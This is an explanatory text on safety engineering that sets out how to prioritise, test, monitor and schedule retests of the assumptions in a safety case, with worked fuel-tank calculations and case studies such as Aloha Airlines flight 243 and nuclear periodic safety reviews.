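NUSAP, which stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree, is an older way of showing how far to trust a number. *Towards a Synthesis*, which describes its use in environmental studies, credits it to a 1990 proposal by Funtowicz and Ravetz. According to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, the assessment is an expert's judgement of how reliable the number is, and the pedigree rates the process that produced the number against several criteria.

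Boeing's engineers could have described their battery estimate this way. The numeral was 1 and the unit was cell ventings per 10 million flight hours. The spread might have been a factor of ten in either direction, and the assessment "uncertain". The pedigree would have been poor, because the figure came from other batteries. A manager who saw all five entries would have had more reason to question the estimate than one who saw only the number.

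Boone, Van der Stede and colleagues (2023), in *NUSAP*, scored the pedigree of the assumptions in a model of the risk from microbes in food. They drew a kite-shaped diagram for each assumption, with red areas where it depended heavily on personal judgement. They thought the exercise led to a useful debate and helped them redesign weak parts of the model. This supports using pedigree scores to find assumptions that need better evidence, but it doesn't show that low-scoring assumptions are the ones that turn out to be false.

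### Which test should come first?

Importance and probability are not enough to decide the order of testing, because a test may be expensive or may miss the problem. A fuller rule is:

priority = chance of violation × harm if nobody notices × chance that the test reveals it ÷ cost of the test

Multiplying the first three terms gives the expected harm that the test would prevent, provided someone fixes the problem in time. Dividing by the cost gives the harm prevented per euro.

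To apply the rule to the tank with invented figures, suppose an overflow costs €500 million and a violation goes unnoticed for the full 20 years. Each extra overflow per 100,000 years then adds €100,000 to the expected loss. If staff used a hose once a year and overfilled the tank 1 in 1,000 times, there would be 100 extra overflows per 100,000 years, which would add €10 million.

| Assumption | Possible violation | Chance of violation | Harm if unnoticed | Chance that the test reveals it | Cost of test | Harm prevented per euro |
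|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel enters only through the two valves | Staff use a hose | 2% | €10 million | 50% | €1,000 | €100 |
| The channels fail independently | 10% of failures have a shared cause | 40% | €1 million | 50% | €4,000 | €50 |
| There are 0.1 demands a year | Demands double | 50% | €100,000 | 80% | €1,000 | €40 |
| Each channel fails on 1 demand in 100 | Both fail twice as often | 20% | €300,000 | 50% | €2,000 | €15 |

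The hose is by far the least likely violation, but it should be tested first because it bypasses both shut-offs and an inspector can look for it cheaply. The doubling of demands is the most likely violation and should be tested third.

All four tests together cost only €8,000 and are worth doing. The order matters if the money runs out or the tests take months. If the company could do only one test but could afford any of them, it should choose the independence test, which prevents the most harm in total, €200,000 compared with €100,000 for the hose test.

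The order changes when the engineers learn something that changes a probability.

| What the engineers learn | Revised chance of violation | Harm prevented per euro | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor has sealed the opening at the top of the tank | Hose: 0.5% | €25 | Independence, demands, hose, channel failures |
| The depot has won a large new customer | Demands: 90% | €72 | Hose, demands, independence, channel failures |
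| Both sensors come from the same production batch | Independence: 90% | About €113 | Independence, hose, demands, channel failures |

A new customer is an event RAND would call a signpost. Anyone who keeps a register of assumptions can treat such an event as a reason to recalculate their order.

The engineers don't need a precise estimate of the chance that staff will use a hose. Nobody can really tell a 2 per cent chance from a 3 per cent chance, and Leveson would object to pretending otherwise. But with the other figures in the first table unchanged, the hose test comes first at any chance above 1 per cent and is worth running at any chance above 1 in 5,000. When a test is cheap and the violation would be very harmful, the rule leads to much the same advice as Leveson's question about what is possible.

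A clean result also changes the order of the tests. If the inspector finds no hose, the chance that staff use one falls from 2 per cent to about 1 per cent, because the inspection catches only half of such cases. If a second inspection would also catch half of the cases the first one missed, it would prevent about €50 of harm per euro spent, roughly the same as the test of independence.

The chance that a test will reveal a problem is easy to overestimate. When Boeing's battery was tested with a nail, the assumption was in fact violated and the possible harm was enormous, but the test had almost no chance of revealing the violation without the ground wire. Under this rule, the test belonged near the bottom of the list until someone attached the wire.

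## How is an assumption tested?

A check is a test only if it could realistically produce a result that counts against the assumption, so Boeing's nail test was not one. People should state beforehand what that result would be and what they will do if they see it. TEPCO had a height to compare new tsunami estimates with, but had not agreed what to do if an estimate exceeded it.

Suppose the fuel tank's engineers assume 0.1 overfill demands a year, and after five years they find two in the log. They may disagree about whether this is a violation or bad luck. They can avoid the argument by deciding, before they open the log, how many demands would count as a violation. The tank becomes too dangerous at about 0.5 demands a year, so the number they choose should distinguish that rate from 0.1.

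| Demands in five years that count as a violation | Chance of a false alarm if the true rate is 0.1 | Chance of missing the problem if the true rate is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One or more | 39% | 8% |
| Two or more | 9% | 29% |
| Three or more | 1% | 54% |

None of these limits is very good, because five years is a short time to watch for something so rare. The best choice depends on how disruptive a false alarm would be. If the response causes little disruption, such as keeping the tank less full while someone looks for the cause, the engineers can reasonably act on a single demand.

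Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for making safety cases more rigorous, apply the same idea to evidence in general. Evidence for a claim should also help to tell the claim from its opposite. They describe one way to measure this:

weight = (*A* − *B*) ÷ (*A* + *B*)

Here *A* is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and *B* is the chance if the claim is false. If two demands count as a violation, a log with fewer than two has a weight of about 0.5. The nail test without the ground wire has a weight near zero. Bloomfield and Rushby would accept rough judgements such as "low" or "high" in most cases, and these would have been enough to show that the nail test was weak evidence.

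### Measuring the assumption directly

The simplest test is to measure what people have assumed. For example, an airline could test whether its pilots respond to TCAS advisories within five seconds by taking the response times from its flight recorders. It would decide beforehand to retrain its crews if more than 1 response in 100 was late.

Even a direct measurement does not fully establish the claim a safety case needs. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby separate a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". The recorders show how quickly pilots responded to past advisories. The useful claim, that pilots will respond quickly to the next one, also depends on their training staying as good as it was.

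### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the airline examines 20 advisories and finds no late responses. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if 1 response in 10 were late, the airline would have a 12 per cent chance of finding none among the 20.

If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers can set this equal to 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

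(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

When a test produces no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. If the true rate were higher than this bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 1 in 20. To support a claim of at most 1 failure in 100, engineers therefore need about 300 trials without a failure.

| Claim | Clean record needed |
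|---|---|
| One of the tank's channels fails on at most 1 demand in 100 | About 300 demands |
| Both channels fail together on at most 5 demands in 10,000 | About 6,000 demands |
| An aircraft's control system fails at most once in a billion hours | About 3 billion hours |

Real demands on the tank come once in ten years, so staff would have to simulate them. At one a week, 300 demands would take almost six years and 6,000 would take about 115 years. The second row matters most for the tank, because a shared cause of failure would show up there. No practical number of trials can support it, so the engineers have to look for shared parts, procedures and people instead.

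The engineers should also fix the number of trials in advance. If one failure occurs, they need about 473 trials in total to support the same claim of 1 in 100. They can't keep testing until they get a run without failures. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if earlier failures are ignored.

Three billion hours is about 342,000 years. The requirement behind this figure, at most one failure in a billion hours, is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so a higher rate for each would be hard to accept.

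Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. If a system just met that target, testers running one copy would wait over a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

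Yet regulators do approve airliners, and the airliners have a good safety record. The explanation in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* is that engineers combine the test with other evidence. If they know nothing else about a system, *n* hours without a failure give it about an even chance of surviving another *n*. But if they are already 95 per cent confident that the software contains no critical faults, the same test can support a prediction about ten times as long. At first, they also need only enough confidence to fly a few aircraft for a few months, for which 10,000 hours of testing might be enough. Confidence in the fleet's whole lifetime can build as experience accumulates. This makes the problem manageable, but much now depends on the prior confidence. The engineers have to justify it with other evidence, such as a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification, and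 the specification could still be wrong.

Fixing a fault also weakens the evidence from earlier trials, because the repair may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to become confident in a repair except by running the software for a long time without a failure. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Testers will find very few of these faults, however carefully they work.

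### Whether the trials are representative

The 3 ÷ *n* rule works only if the trials are independent and represent real use, and both conditions are assumptions too. If a technician closes a valve 300 times in one afternoon, the result is weak evidence of how the valve will behave after a winter without use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability can vary considerably from one user to another, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from results in another.

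An average can also hide a dangerous condition. Suppose a driverless car's cameras detect a pedestrian in all 300 trials, 15 of them in heavy rain. The upper bound on the overall failure rate is 1 per cent, but for heavy rain alone it is about 18 per cent. If the company then starts a service in a rainier city, the first figure no longer applies.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate record for each situation. For instance, two kinds of weather, two wind speeds and two times of day give eight situations. Engineers estimate a failure rate for each one and weight it by how often they expect the situation to occur. In a trial with software that detects objects in road images, the method exposed weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single failure rate hid. The problem of representativeness remains, because engineers must still assume that the failure rate is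 roughly constant within each situation and that they have divided up the conditions sensibly. If glare from a wet road blinds the camera, for example, eight situations defined without regard to glare will not reveal the cause.

### Stress testing

Engineers can learn more from a single trial if they make the conditions worse than any they expect. They commonly test a new pressure vessel by filling it with water and raising the pressure above the highest level expected in service. If the vessel survives, it will presumably survive ordinary pressures too.

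For the fuel tank, the assumption might be that the valve closes within ten seconds when fuel flows at 1,000 litres a minute. The engineers could pump at 1,500 litres a minute and time the valve. If it closes in nine seconds, the assumption has some margin. If it takes twelve, the assumption may still be true at the normal flow, but a busier depot or a worn valve could make it false. The engineers should decide before the test which results would make them replace the valve, or they may be tempted to dismiss a bad result as unrealistic.

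This reasoning depends on failure becoming more likely as the stress increases, which often isn't true of software. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software fails because of particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than because an identifiable stress is too high. A program that handles 10,000 messages a second may still fail when two particular messages arrive in the wrong order. Ariane 5's guidance software is a partial exception, but testers would still have had to think of increasing horizontal velocity.

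### Reviewing the argument

Some assumptions are hard to measure, such as the assumption that a list of hazards is complete. Reviewers can test these by looking for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt the argument that relies on the assumption. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of defeaters by what they attack.

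| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | "This channel failed in 3 of its last 50 tests" |
| Undermining | The evidence | "The technician signed for tests that nobody ran" |
| Undercutting | The inference from the evidence to the claim | "The tests used water, but the tank holds fuel" |

Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield and Rushby proposed in 2020, makes the search for defeaters part of writing the safety case. The reviewer first attaches a doubt to any claim, inference or piece of evidence in the diagram. The doubt can be as vague as "I think there's something missing here". The software then treats the affected claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the overall claim of safety. It does not treat these claims as false, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

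Someone then has to investigate the doubt. They can refute it with a separate argument. If the doubt is right, they can change the safety case or the system. Or they can accept it as a residual risk, provided they explain why its likelihood and consequences are tolerable. Refuted doubts can stay on file so that later reviewers with the same doubt can see the answer.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) illustrates the method with an electrician who argues that a newly installed light is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all OK. The argument also needs the claim that nothing else matters. A reviewer objects that the light may work now but fail soon, because any of the three parts could wear out. The electrician can partly answer this by showing that the bulb is a long-lasting LED. But nobody has shown that the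 switch and wiring will last, so the objection stands and the electrician has to extend the case to cover the future.

The same kind of questioning can improve a case based on failure-free tests. In an example from the 2020 proposal, engineers claim that a system is reliable because it passed a certain number of tests. A reviewer asks whether an unreliable system could have done the same, and the engineers realise that they must also show there were no failures between those passes. The reviewer then asks whether they tested the software that will actually run, and how they know that each result was correct. They have checked their way of judging results only on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since, that check doesn't show that their method works for the new ones.

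A company can also ask a second team to build a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby expect such a team to find doubts that the team that wrote the safety case would miss. The second team's task is easier because it needs only one strong defeater to make its case, while the first team has to deal with every credible one.

The method has no fixed rule for deciding when a doubt is small enough to accept. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies it to the claim that a company's monitoring will detect every new kind of cyberattack within a day. A reviewer might doubt that detection will always be that quick. If the company judges the remaining doubt minor, it can leave the doubt out when it weighs the evidence. A company that wants to release its product has a reason to judge doubts minor, which is an argument for using outside reviewers.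 Outside reviewers have since tried the method on a published safety case from Google DeepMind, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes.

### Monitoring in operation

An assumption that passes every test before release can still become false afterwards. UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, therefore requires companies to keep testing their safety cases with data from vehicles in use.

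The standard's main tool is the safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), crossing the threshold means the claim is false. For example, a fleet's average speed becomes an indicator only when someone attaches it to a claim and says what speed would disprove that claim.

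Suppose a driverless taxi company claims that its cars will detect at least 9,999 in every 10,000 pedestrians in time to stop. The indicator could be the share of pedestrians detected too late. This is a leading indicator, because it can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. The number of collisions with pedestrians is a lagging indicator, and UL 4600 does not let companies rely on lagging indicators alone. It also recommends comparing the two, since a leading indicator that never changes before a collision does not help predict collisions.

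A monitor needs five entries before anyone switches it on.

| Field | Driverless taxi | Fuel tank |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The cars detect pedestrians in time to stop | There are 0.1 overfill demands a year |
| Signal | The share of pedestrians detected too late, according to a separate sensor | Demands in the shut-off system's log |
| Threshold | More than 1 in 10,000 over the last million pedestrians | One demand within five years |
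| Response and deadline | Reduce the fleet's top speed within an hour; find the cause within three days or stop the service | Lower the maximum fill level the same day; find the cause within a month |
| Responsible person | The head of fleet safety, who can stop the service without asking anyone | The depot's safety engineer, who can refuse deliveries |

Reducing the speed helps because a slower car needs less distance to stop and so has more time to detect a pedestrian. Ratiu and colleagues also list stronger responses, such as keeping the cars out of certain areas or grounding the whole fleet.

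The deadline depends on how quickly the harm could accumulate. Suppose a faulty update causes one serious collision per million kilometres. A single car that drives 200 kilometres a day would take almost 14 years, on average, to have a collision. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would have one every five days, so a month's delay would mean about six collisions. A deadline that was sensible during a trial with ten cars may be far too long once the fleet has grown.

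### How monitors fail

A monitor can miss the failure it is supposed to detect. If the taxi company counted late detections using only the cameras, it would not count a pedestrian whom the cameras never saw. The indicator would look better as the cameras missed more pedestrians, which is why the table specifies a separate sensor. Ratiu and colleagues point out more generally that a claim can be false even though its indicator has stayed within the threshold.

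Large safety cases contain more claims than anyone can monitor, so some will have no indicator. A claim may also be too weak to start with. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that UL 4600 leaves the company to define what "safe" means. An indicator can therefore stay within a threshold that was never strict enough.

Other failures happen after an alarm goes off. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots, notes that monitoring gives little protection if the warning comes too late or if operators lack the information, time or authority to act on it. A warning also does not help if nobody notices it, as happened at Überlingen. Staff can also weaken an alarm, as they did at Bhopal, so a company can require that someone who does not have to work with the alarm every day approve such changes.

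Ratiu and colleagues suggest adding indicators that check whether the other indicators are working. One of these counts accidents that happened without a warning from any lower-level indicator. Another counts cases where a high-level claim failed although the indicators for the claims beneath it looked normal. A near miss can reveal this second problem before an accident does. They present these indicators as a starting point, derived from looking for weaknesses in the argument rather than from trials on a fleet.

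When a monitor reports nothing, the assumption may be holding or the monitor may be broken. Staff can find out which by creating the condition that should set off the monitor, such as moving a dummy into the path of a test car. They will have to repeat this test, because a working monitor can later break without anyone noticing.

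## When must an assumption be tested again?

A test result describes the day of the test. A valve that closed in nine seconds in March may have seized by October, and nobody will know until someone tests it again or the tank overfills. People therefore have to decide how long to rely on a result. The basic rule is:

time between tests + time needed to respond < time from violation to harm

An assumption can fail the day after a test, so the interval between tests plus the time needed to fix the problem must be shorter than the time the failure takes to cause harm. Suppose a company assumes that the steel floor of a fuel tank is thick enough not to leak. Corrosion that began just after an inspection could eat through the floor in six years, and emptying the tank and replacing the floor would take up to a year. The company must therefore inspect the floor at intervals of less than five years.

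The response time includes the time people take to decide what to do. About three years after its alarming tsunami estimate, TEPCO was still deciding. A company can sometimes satisfy the rule by responding faster instead of testing more often, for example by keeping spare steel plates in stock and a contractor on call.

Nobody knows exactly how long it takes for a violation to cause harm, so it is sensible to use the shortest plausible estimate. If a resident tapes over a boiler's vent, harm may follow within a single evening. No practical inspection schedule would be frequent enough to prevent this, so a house with a boiler like this needs a carbon monoxide alarm.

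### Calendar, events and continuous monitoring

People can repeat a check on a fixed schedule, after a particular event, or all the time. Each option suits different assumptions.

| When to check | Assumptions it suits | Example for the fuel tank | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a schedule | Those that fail gradually or without anyone noticing | The valve still closes | A failure soon after the check |
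| After an event | Those that a recognisable change could break | The valve seals can withstand the fuel | A change that nobody reports |
| All the time | Those that can fail quickly and that a sensor can measure | The controller has power | Anything the sensor cannot detect, including its own faults |

Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides on safety devices, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, show how much continuous monitoring can help. If a device reports its own fault, it is out of action only until someone repairs it, which may take a few hours, whereas a hidden fault can last until the next test or until someone needs the device.

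Software often needs retesting after a change more than on a schedule. An unchanged program does not wear out, unlike a valve, which corrodes even when idle. RVS's *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* therefore treats a program's probability of failing on a demand as constant over its service life. Repeating the same test on an unchanged program every year would reveal little. But an update, a new operating environment or the retraining of an AI model can immediately invalidate the old result.

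Some assumptions need to be tested again both after a relevant change and at regular intervals. When one technician takes over both of the tank's sensors, its engineers should recheck whether the two channels are independent. They should also recheck every few years, in case this has happened without anyone telling them.

### How often to test an idle safety device

The basic rule is hard to apply to the tank's shut-off valves because a seized valve does no harm until the tank next overfills, which might be tomorrow or in 20 years. Engineers can't test the valves often enough to rule out an overflow, so they choose an interval between tests that makes one sufficiently unlikely. They call the periodic test a proof test.

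The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024), a guide from an industry group concerned with the standard IEC 61508, derives the usual formula. Suppose a device develops hidden faults at a steady rate of λ per hour, and staff test it every *T* hours. Just after a test, the probability that it has a fault is zero. The probability rises in almost a straight line to about λ*T* just before the next test, when staff find and repair any fault, and it drops back to zero. On a graph the line looks like the teeth of a saw, and its average height is half the peak:

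average unavailability ≈ λ*T* ÷ 2

Unavailability is the share of time in which the device would not work if someone needed it. For one of the tank's channels, λ is 2.28 faults per million hours and the test is yearly, so *T* is 8,760 hours:

0.00000228 × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.01

The tank's engineers used this failure probability of 1 in 100 in their safety case. The figure depends on the easily overlooked assumption that somebody will test the channel every year.

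For two channels tested on the same day, the probability that both have a fault *t* hours later is about (λ*t*)². This is a curve that gets steeper, so its average is only a third of its peak:

(1 ÷ *T*) × ∫₀ᵀ (λ*t*)² d*t* = (λ*T*)² ÷ 3

Multiplying this by 0.1 overfill demands a year gives the expected number of overflows. The table compares it with the result of calculating each channel separately and multiplying the two averages.

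| Test interval | Each channel's average unavailability | Overflows in 100,000 years if engineers multiply the averages | Overflows in 100,000 years from the correct formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Two years | 2 in 100 | 4.0 | 5.3 |

The limit is 5 overflows in 100,000 years. Testing every two years would put the tank just over that limit, and the longest acceptable interval is about 23 months. Engineers who multiplied the averages would wrongly conclude that they could safely test every two years.

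Multiplying the two channels' average failure probabilities gives too low an answer because both channels are most reliable just after the test and least reliable just before the next one. Their weakest periods coincide, so the probability of a double failure is a third higher than the product of the averages.

Staff could avoid this by testing the channels at different times. If they tested each channel every two years, alternating so that they tested one each year, the expected rate would fall to about 3.3 overflows in 100,000 years. The 61508 Association notes that companies very rarely test a safety system's sensors in rotation like this.

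### What the formula leaves out

These figures exclude shared causes of failure, which add roughly βλ*T* ÷ 2 to the unavailability. If β is 10 per cent, the total would be about 5.3 overflows in 100,000 years, even with both channels tested every six months.

Alternating the tests helps here too, provided staff who find a fault in one channel immediately test the other. According to the 61508 Association, this halves the effect of shared causes of failure in a two-channel system, because staff have two chances to find the fault in each interval.

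Engineers who use the formula also assume that they know the failure rate. The 61508 Association warns that rates for similar components can vary by a factor of three in either direction, depending on the conditions where they are installed. If the tank's true rate were three times as high, the tank would overflow 12 times in 100,000 years with yearly tests, and staff would have to test about every seven months. Staff would be slow to discover this from the tank's own records, because at the assumed rate they would expect about 50 clean yearly tests of a channel before finding a fault. Companies therefore need to combine records from many similar devices.

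A third condition is that the test finds every hidden fault. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance for inspectors published by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says that tests sometimes fail to do this. For instance, staff can't fire a canister of explosion-suppressing powder without using it up. Some parts can't be tested in the usual way while the plant is running, and testing others would expose workers to high pressure or toxic chemicals.

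Faults that the test cannot find build up from year to year. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, describe the result as a saw-tooth curve in which each peak is higher than the last. If the tank's yearly test finds 90 per cent of faults and the rest stay hidden for the tank's 20-year life, the expected rate rises from 1.3 overflows in 100,000 years to about 10. Missing a small share of faults can therefore raise the rate more than doubling the interval between tests. Replacing or completely overhauling both channels every five years, in addition to the yearly test, would reduce the rate to about 2.4.

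HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* adds that the simple formula applies only when demands occur at most once a year and no more than twice as often as the tests. The formula also assumes that repairs take little time compared with the interval between tests. The tank easily meets the first condition.

A reviewer learns little from a test interval alone, because it depends on so many conditions. HSE's *Discipline guidance* asks companies to state in their safety reports how often they carry out proof tests and how they arrived at that frequency. Each entry in an assumption register could include the same information, so that anyone who learns of a new failure rate knows which intervals to recalculate.

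### Damage tolerance in aircraft

Aircraft engineers often have a better idea of how long a violation takes to cause harm, because cracks in metal grow over many flights. Under an approach called damage tolerance, they assume that a structure already has cracks and work out how long inspectors have to find them. A crack first becomes large enough for inspectors to detect, and later reaches a critical size at which the structure may break. The interval is:

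inspection interval = time from detectable size to critical size ÷ safety factor

The time before the crack becomes detectable does not count, because an inspection during that time would find nothing.

Suppose a crack takes 20,000 flights to grow from detectable to critical size. With a safety factor of two, inspectors must look every 10,000 flights, which normally gives them two chances to find the crack. If each inspection finds 90 per cent of such cracks and the inspections are independent, inspectors will miss about 1 crack in 100. But if they use the same unsuitable instrument both times, the second inspection may not find any cracks that the first one missed.

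Dayton Aerospace, an American consultancy, quotes a rule with this factor of two. Each repeat inspection must come within half the time a crack takes to grow from the smallest detectable size to the critical size. The first inspection must come within half the time a crack takes to grow to the critical size from the largest flaw likely to be there at the start. FAA (1998) adopted a similar principle for the first inspection of airliners, based on how quickly a crack would grow from a manufacturing defect that the factory might miss.

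The safety factor exists because aircraft in service can suffer damage faster than engineers expect. AFGROW's *Required Periods Of Safe Damage Growth*, part of a handbook on damage-tolerant design, explains that analysis and laboratory tests may not cover all the uncertainties in crack growth. The factor gives some protection against cracks growing faster than predicted, but much less against cracks that grow in a way nobody has considered.

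### Aloha Airlines flight 243

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was levelling off at 24,000 feet on a short flight between Hawaiian islands when an 18-foot (5.5-metre) section of its upper fuselage tore away. The rush of air swept a flight attendant out of the aircraft and killed her. The crew landed on Maui, and the other 94 people on board survived, eight of them with serious injuries.

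According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, a review of the accident, engineers had assumed that reinforcing strips would stop any large crack in the fuselage skin, and that the skin would then flap open and let the cabin air out safely. A special inspection programme for older 737s left out this part of the skin because anyone would notice such damage. Several tests and the fleet's record had seemed to confirm the assumption.

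On early 737s, glue was supposed to carry the load where two panels of the skin overlapped. In some places the glue had never stuck properly, and moisture got in and loosened more of it. The rivets had to carry the load instead, and small cracks formed around many neighbouring rivets. Such cracks are hard to detect and can suddenly join into one long crack. This undermines the calculation of an inspection interval, because very little time may pass between the first detectable crack and structural failure.

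The airline also measured its inspection interval in flight hours, which was the wrong unit. Pressurising the cabin on each flight causes most of a fuselage's fatigue, so the number of flights matters more. Aloha's flights were unusually short. The accident aircraft had made 89,680 flights, averaging 24 minutes each, and Aloha's fleet accumulated flights at about twice the rate Boeing had allowed for. The NTSB concluded that, although Aloha scheduled major structural inspections every 15,000 flight hours rather than the 20,000 Boeing recommended, an aircraft could make one and a half times as many flights as it should before the appropriate inspection.

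More frequent inspections might still have missed the damage. In 1987 the FAA ordered airlines to inspect two of the fuselage joints, although Boeing had recommended checking others as well. The joint that failed was not one of the two. Aloha had inspected and repaired one of the required joints, but after the accident investigators found cracks in it that the required electrical test would have revealed if done properly. They could not establish whether anyone had done the test at all. A passenger noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding but did not tell the crew.

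The NTSB report *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* gave the probable cause as the failure of the airline's maintenance programme to detect the damage. That is fair to the airline, but Boeing and the FAA had also relied on inspections without making sure they would work. Boeing had evaluated Aloha's maintenance and noted the poor condition of its most heavily used 737s. It discussed these findings only with the airline, and the FAA's inspector was refused access to them.

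Regulators later relied less on inspections. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that an industry task force would recommend modifying older aircraft instead of inspecting them ever more often. The FAA no longer accepts inspections alone where many small cracks could together weaken a structure. Manufacturers must show that such damage is unlikely before the aircraft reaches its limit of validity. This limit is a kind of validity period, the time or amount of use for which people may rely on a safety case without new evidence. Inspection intervals were still unsettled decades later, when a working group's report to the FAA (2023) discussed adding guidance on how often to inspect for cracks that affect one another.

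### Periodic safety reviews of nuclear plants

Nuclear operators also review the whole plant, because a test of a single valve or joint can't show whether the rest of a safety case is out of date. The IAEA's *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (SSG-25, 2013) describes a review of all important aspects of safety, typically carried out every ten years. An operator may also use such a review to support a decision about renewing the plant's licence or restarting it after a long shutdown.

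The reviewers check whether the plant still matches its original design. *Periodic Safety Reviews (PSRs)*, from EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, explains that they also compare the plant's design and operation with current safety standards. An unchanged plant can fail this comparison because engineers may have learned more about earthquakes or fires since it was built. Reviewers can therefore find assumptions that new knowledge has made outdated, which a proof test would never reveal.

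Retesting assumptions is important for old plants. By August 2024, about 68 per cent of the world's operating nuclear plants were more than 30 years old and about 33 per cent were more than 40, according to IAEA (2024). The guidance also needs updating, and IAEA's *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) is a draft revision of SSG-25.

Ten years between reviews is far too long for many individual assumptions. A plant that finished its review in 2007 would not have been due for another until 2017, six years after the Fukushima tsunami. EPRI notes that the periodic review supplements routine and special reviews. If a new estimate exceeds the plant's assumed flood height, the plant should start a special review at once.

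### Management of change

Companies can catch many violations before they happen through management of change, a procedure in which someone reviews a proposed change before anyone carries it out. With an assumption register, the reviewer can look up which assumptions the change might break, and the owners of those assumptions can test them again before the change is made.

The procedure has to cover new suppliers, smaller night shifts and longer gaps between tests as well as new equipment, because these can also break an assumption. So can a change made to accommodate an earlier one. At Bhopal, for example, the alarm threshold was raised after the refrigeration was turned off. A reviewer who asked what else depended on the refrigeration unit might have stopped both changes.

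Small changes are harder to control because each looks harmless on its own. Suppose the depot raises the flow into the tank by 5 per cent a year, starting from 1,000 litres a minute. After nine years the flow is about 1,550 litres a minute, above the 1,500 at which engineers stress-tested the valve. Reviewers should therefore compare each proposed increase with the conditions in the last test, not with the previous year's conditions.

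Temporary changes need an end date. If staff are allowed to fill the tank through a hose while a valve is under repair, someone should check after the repair that the hose has been removed.

Some changes happen outside the company, or without anyone deciding on them, so nobody submits them for review. The register can list outside events that call for a new test, such as an overflow at another depot with the same valves or a new study of failure rates. The company still needs scheduled checks to catch changes that would otherwise go unnoticed, such as staff gradually becoming less careful.

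### Testing too often

Testing as often as possible may not be safest, because a test usually takes the safeguard out of service. Suppose each test of one of the tank's channels takes eight hours, and the depot keeps filling the tank during the test. The channel is unavailable both when it has a hidden fault and when staff are testing it.

| Test interval | Unavailable because of hidden faults | Unavailable because of testing | Total |
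|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Three months | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| One year | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Two years | 2.0% | Under 0.1% | 2.0% |

Monthly tests leave the channel slightly less available than yearly ones. If each test takes *d* hours and the channel's failure rate is λ per hour, its total unavailability is lowest at a test interval of √(2*d* ÷ λ), which for this channel is a little over three and a half months. The depot could avoid losing protection during tests by not filling the tank then, but it would lose business.

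Repairs can cause more unavailability than the hidden faults that tests are meant to find. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, a pair of channels has a fault rate of 1 per million hours, a yearly test and repairs that take a month. If staff disconnect both channels during a repair and the plant keeps running, repairs cause about 57 times as much unavailability as hidden faults. If they disconnect only the faulty channel, repairs and hidden faults cause roughly equal amounts.

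A test can also introduce a fault. For example, a technician might forget to reconnect a sensor or reopen a valve. Suppose that after 1 test in 1,000, both of the tank's channels are left disconnected until the next test. This would add 10 overflows in 100,000 years, twice the limit, whether the tests were monthly or yearly, because with more frequent tests staff would find each mistake sooner but also make more of them. Having different people test the two channels on different days would help more. As Control Global's *How to develop SIF proof tests* points out, a test procedure should also include the steps for putting the system back in service.

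Even a harmless test costs money, and each extra one brings less benefit. Suppose again that an overflow costs €500 million and that the tank will be in use for 20 years. Testing every six months instead of every year would prevent about €100,000 of expected harm, or €5,000 for each additional round of tests. Testing every three months instead of every six would prevent only about €25,000 more, or roughly €600 for each additional round. These figures leave out shared causes, which would make frequent testing more worthwhile.

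### When a test is missed

If staff miss a test, the last result gradually stops being a good reason to rely on the device. The average unavailability does not show how quickly this happens. Just before a yearly test, the tank's overflow rate is about 4 in 100,000 years, three times its average. Without the test, the rate passes 5 in 100,000 years about 13 months after the last test and reaches 16 after two years.

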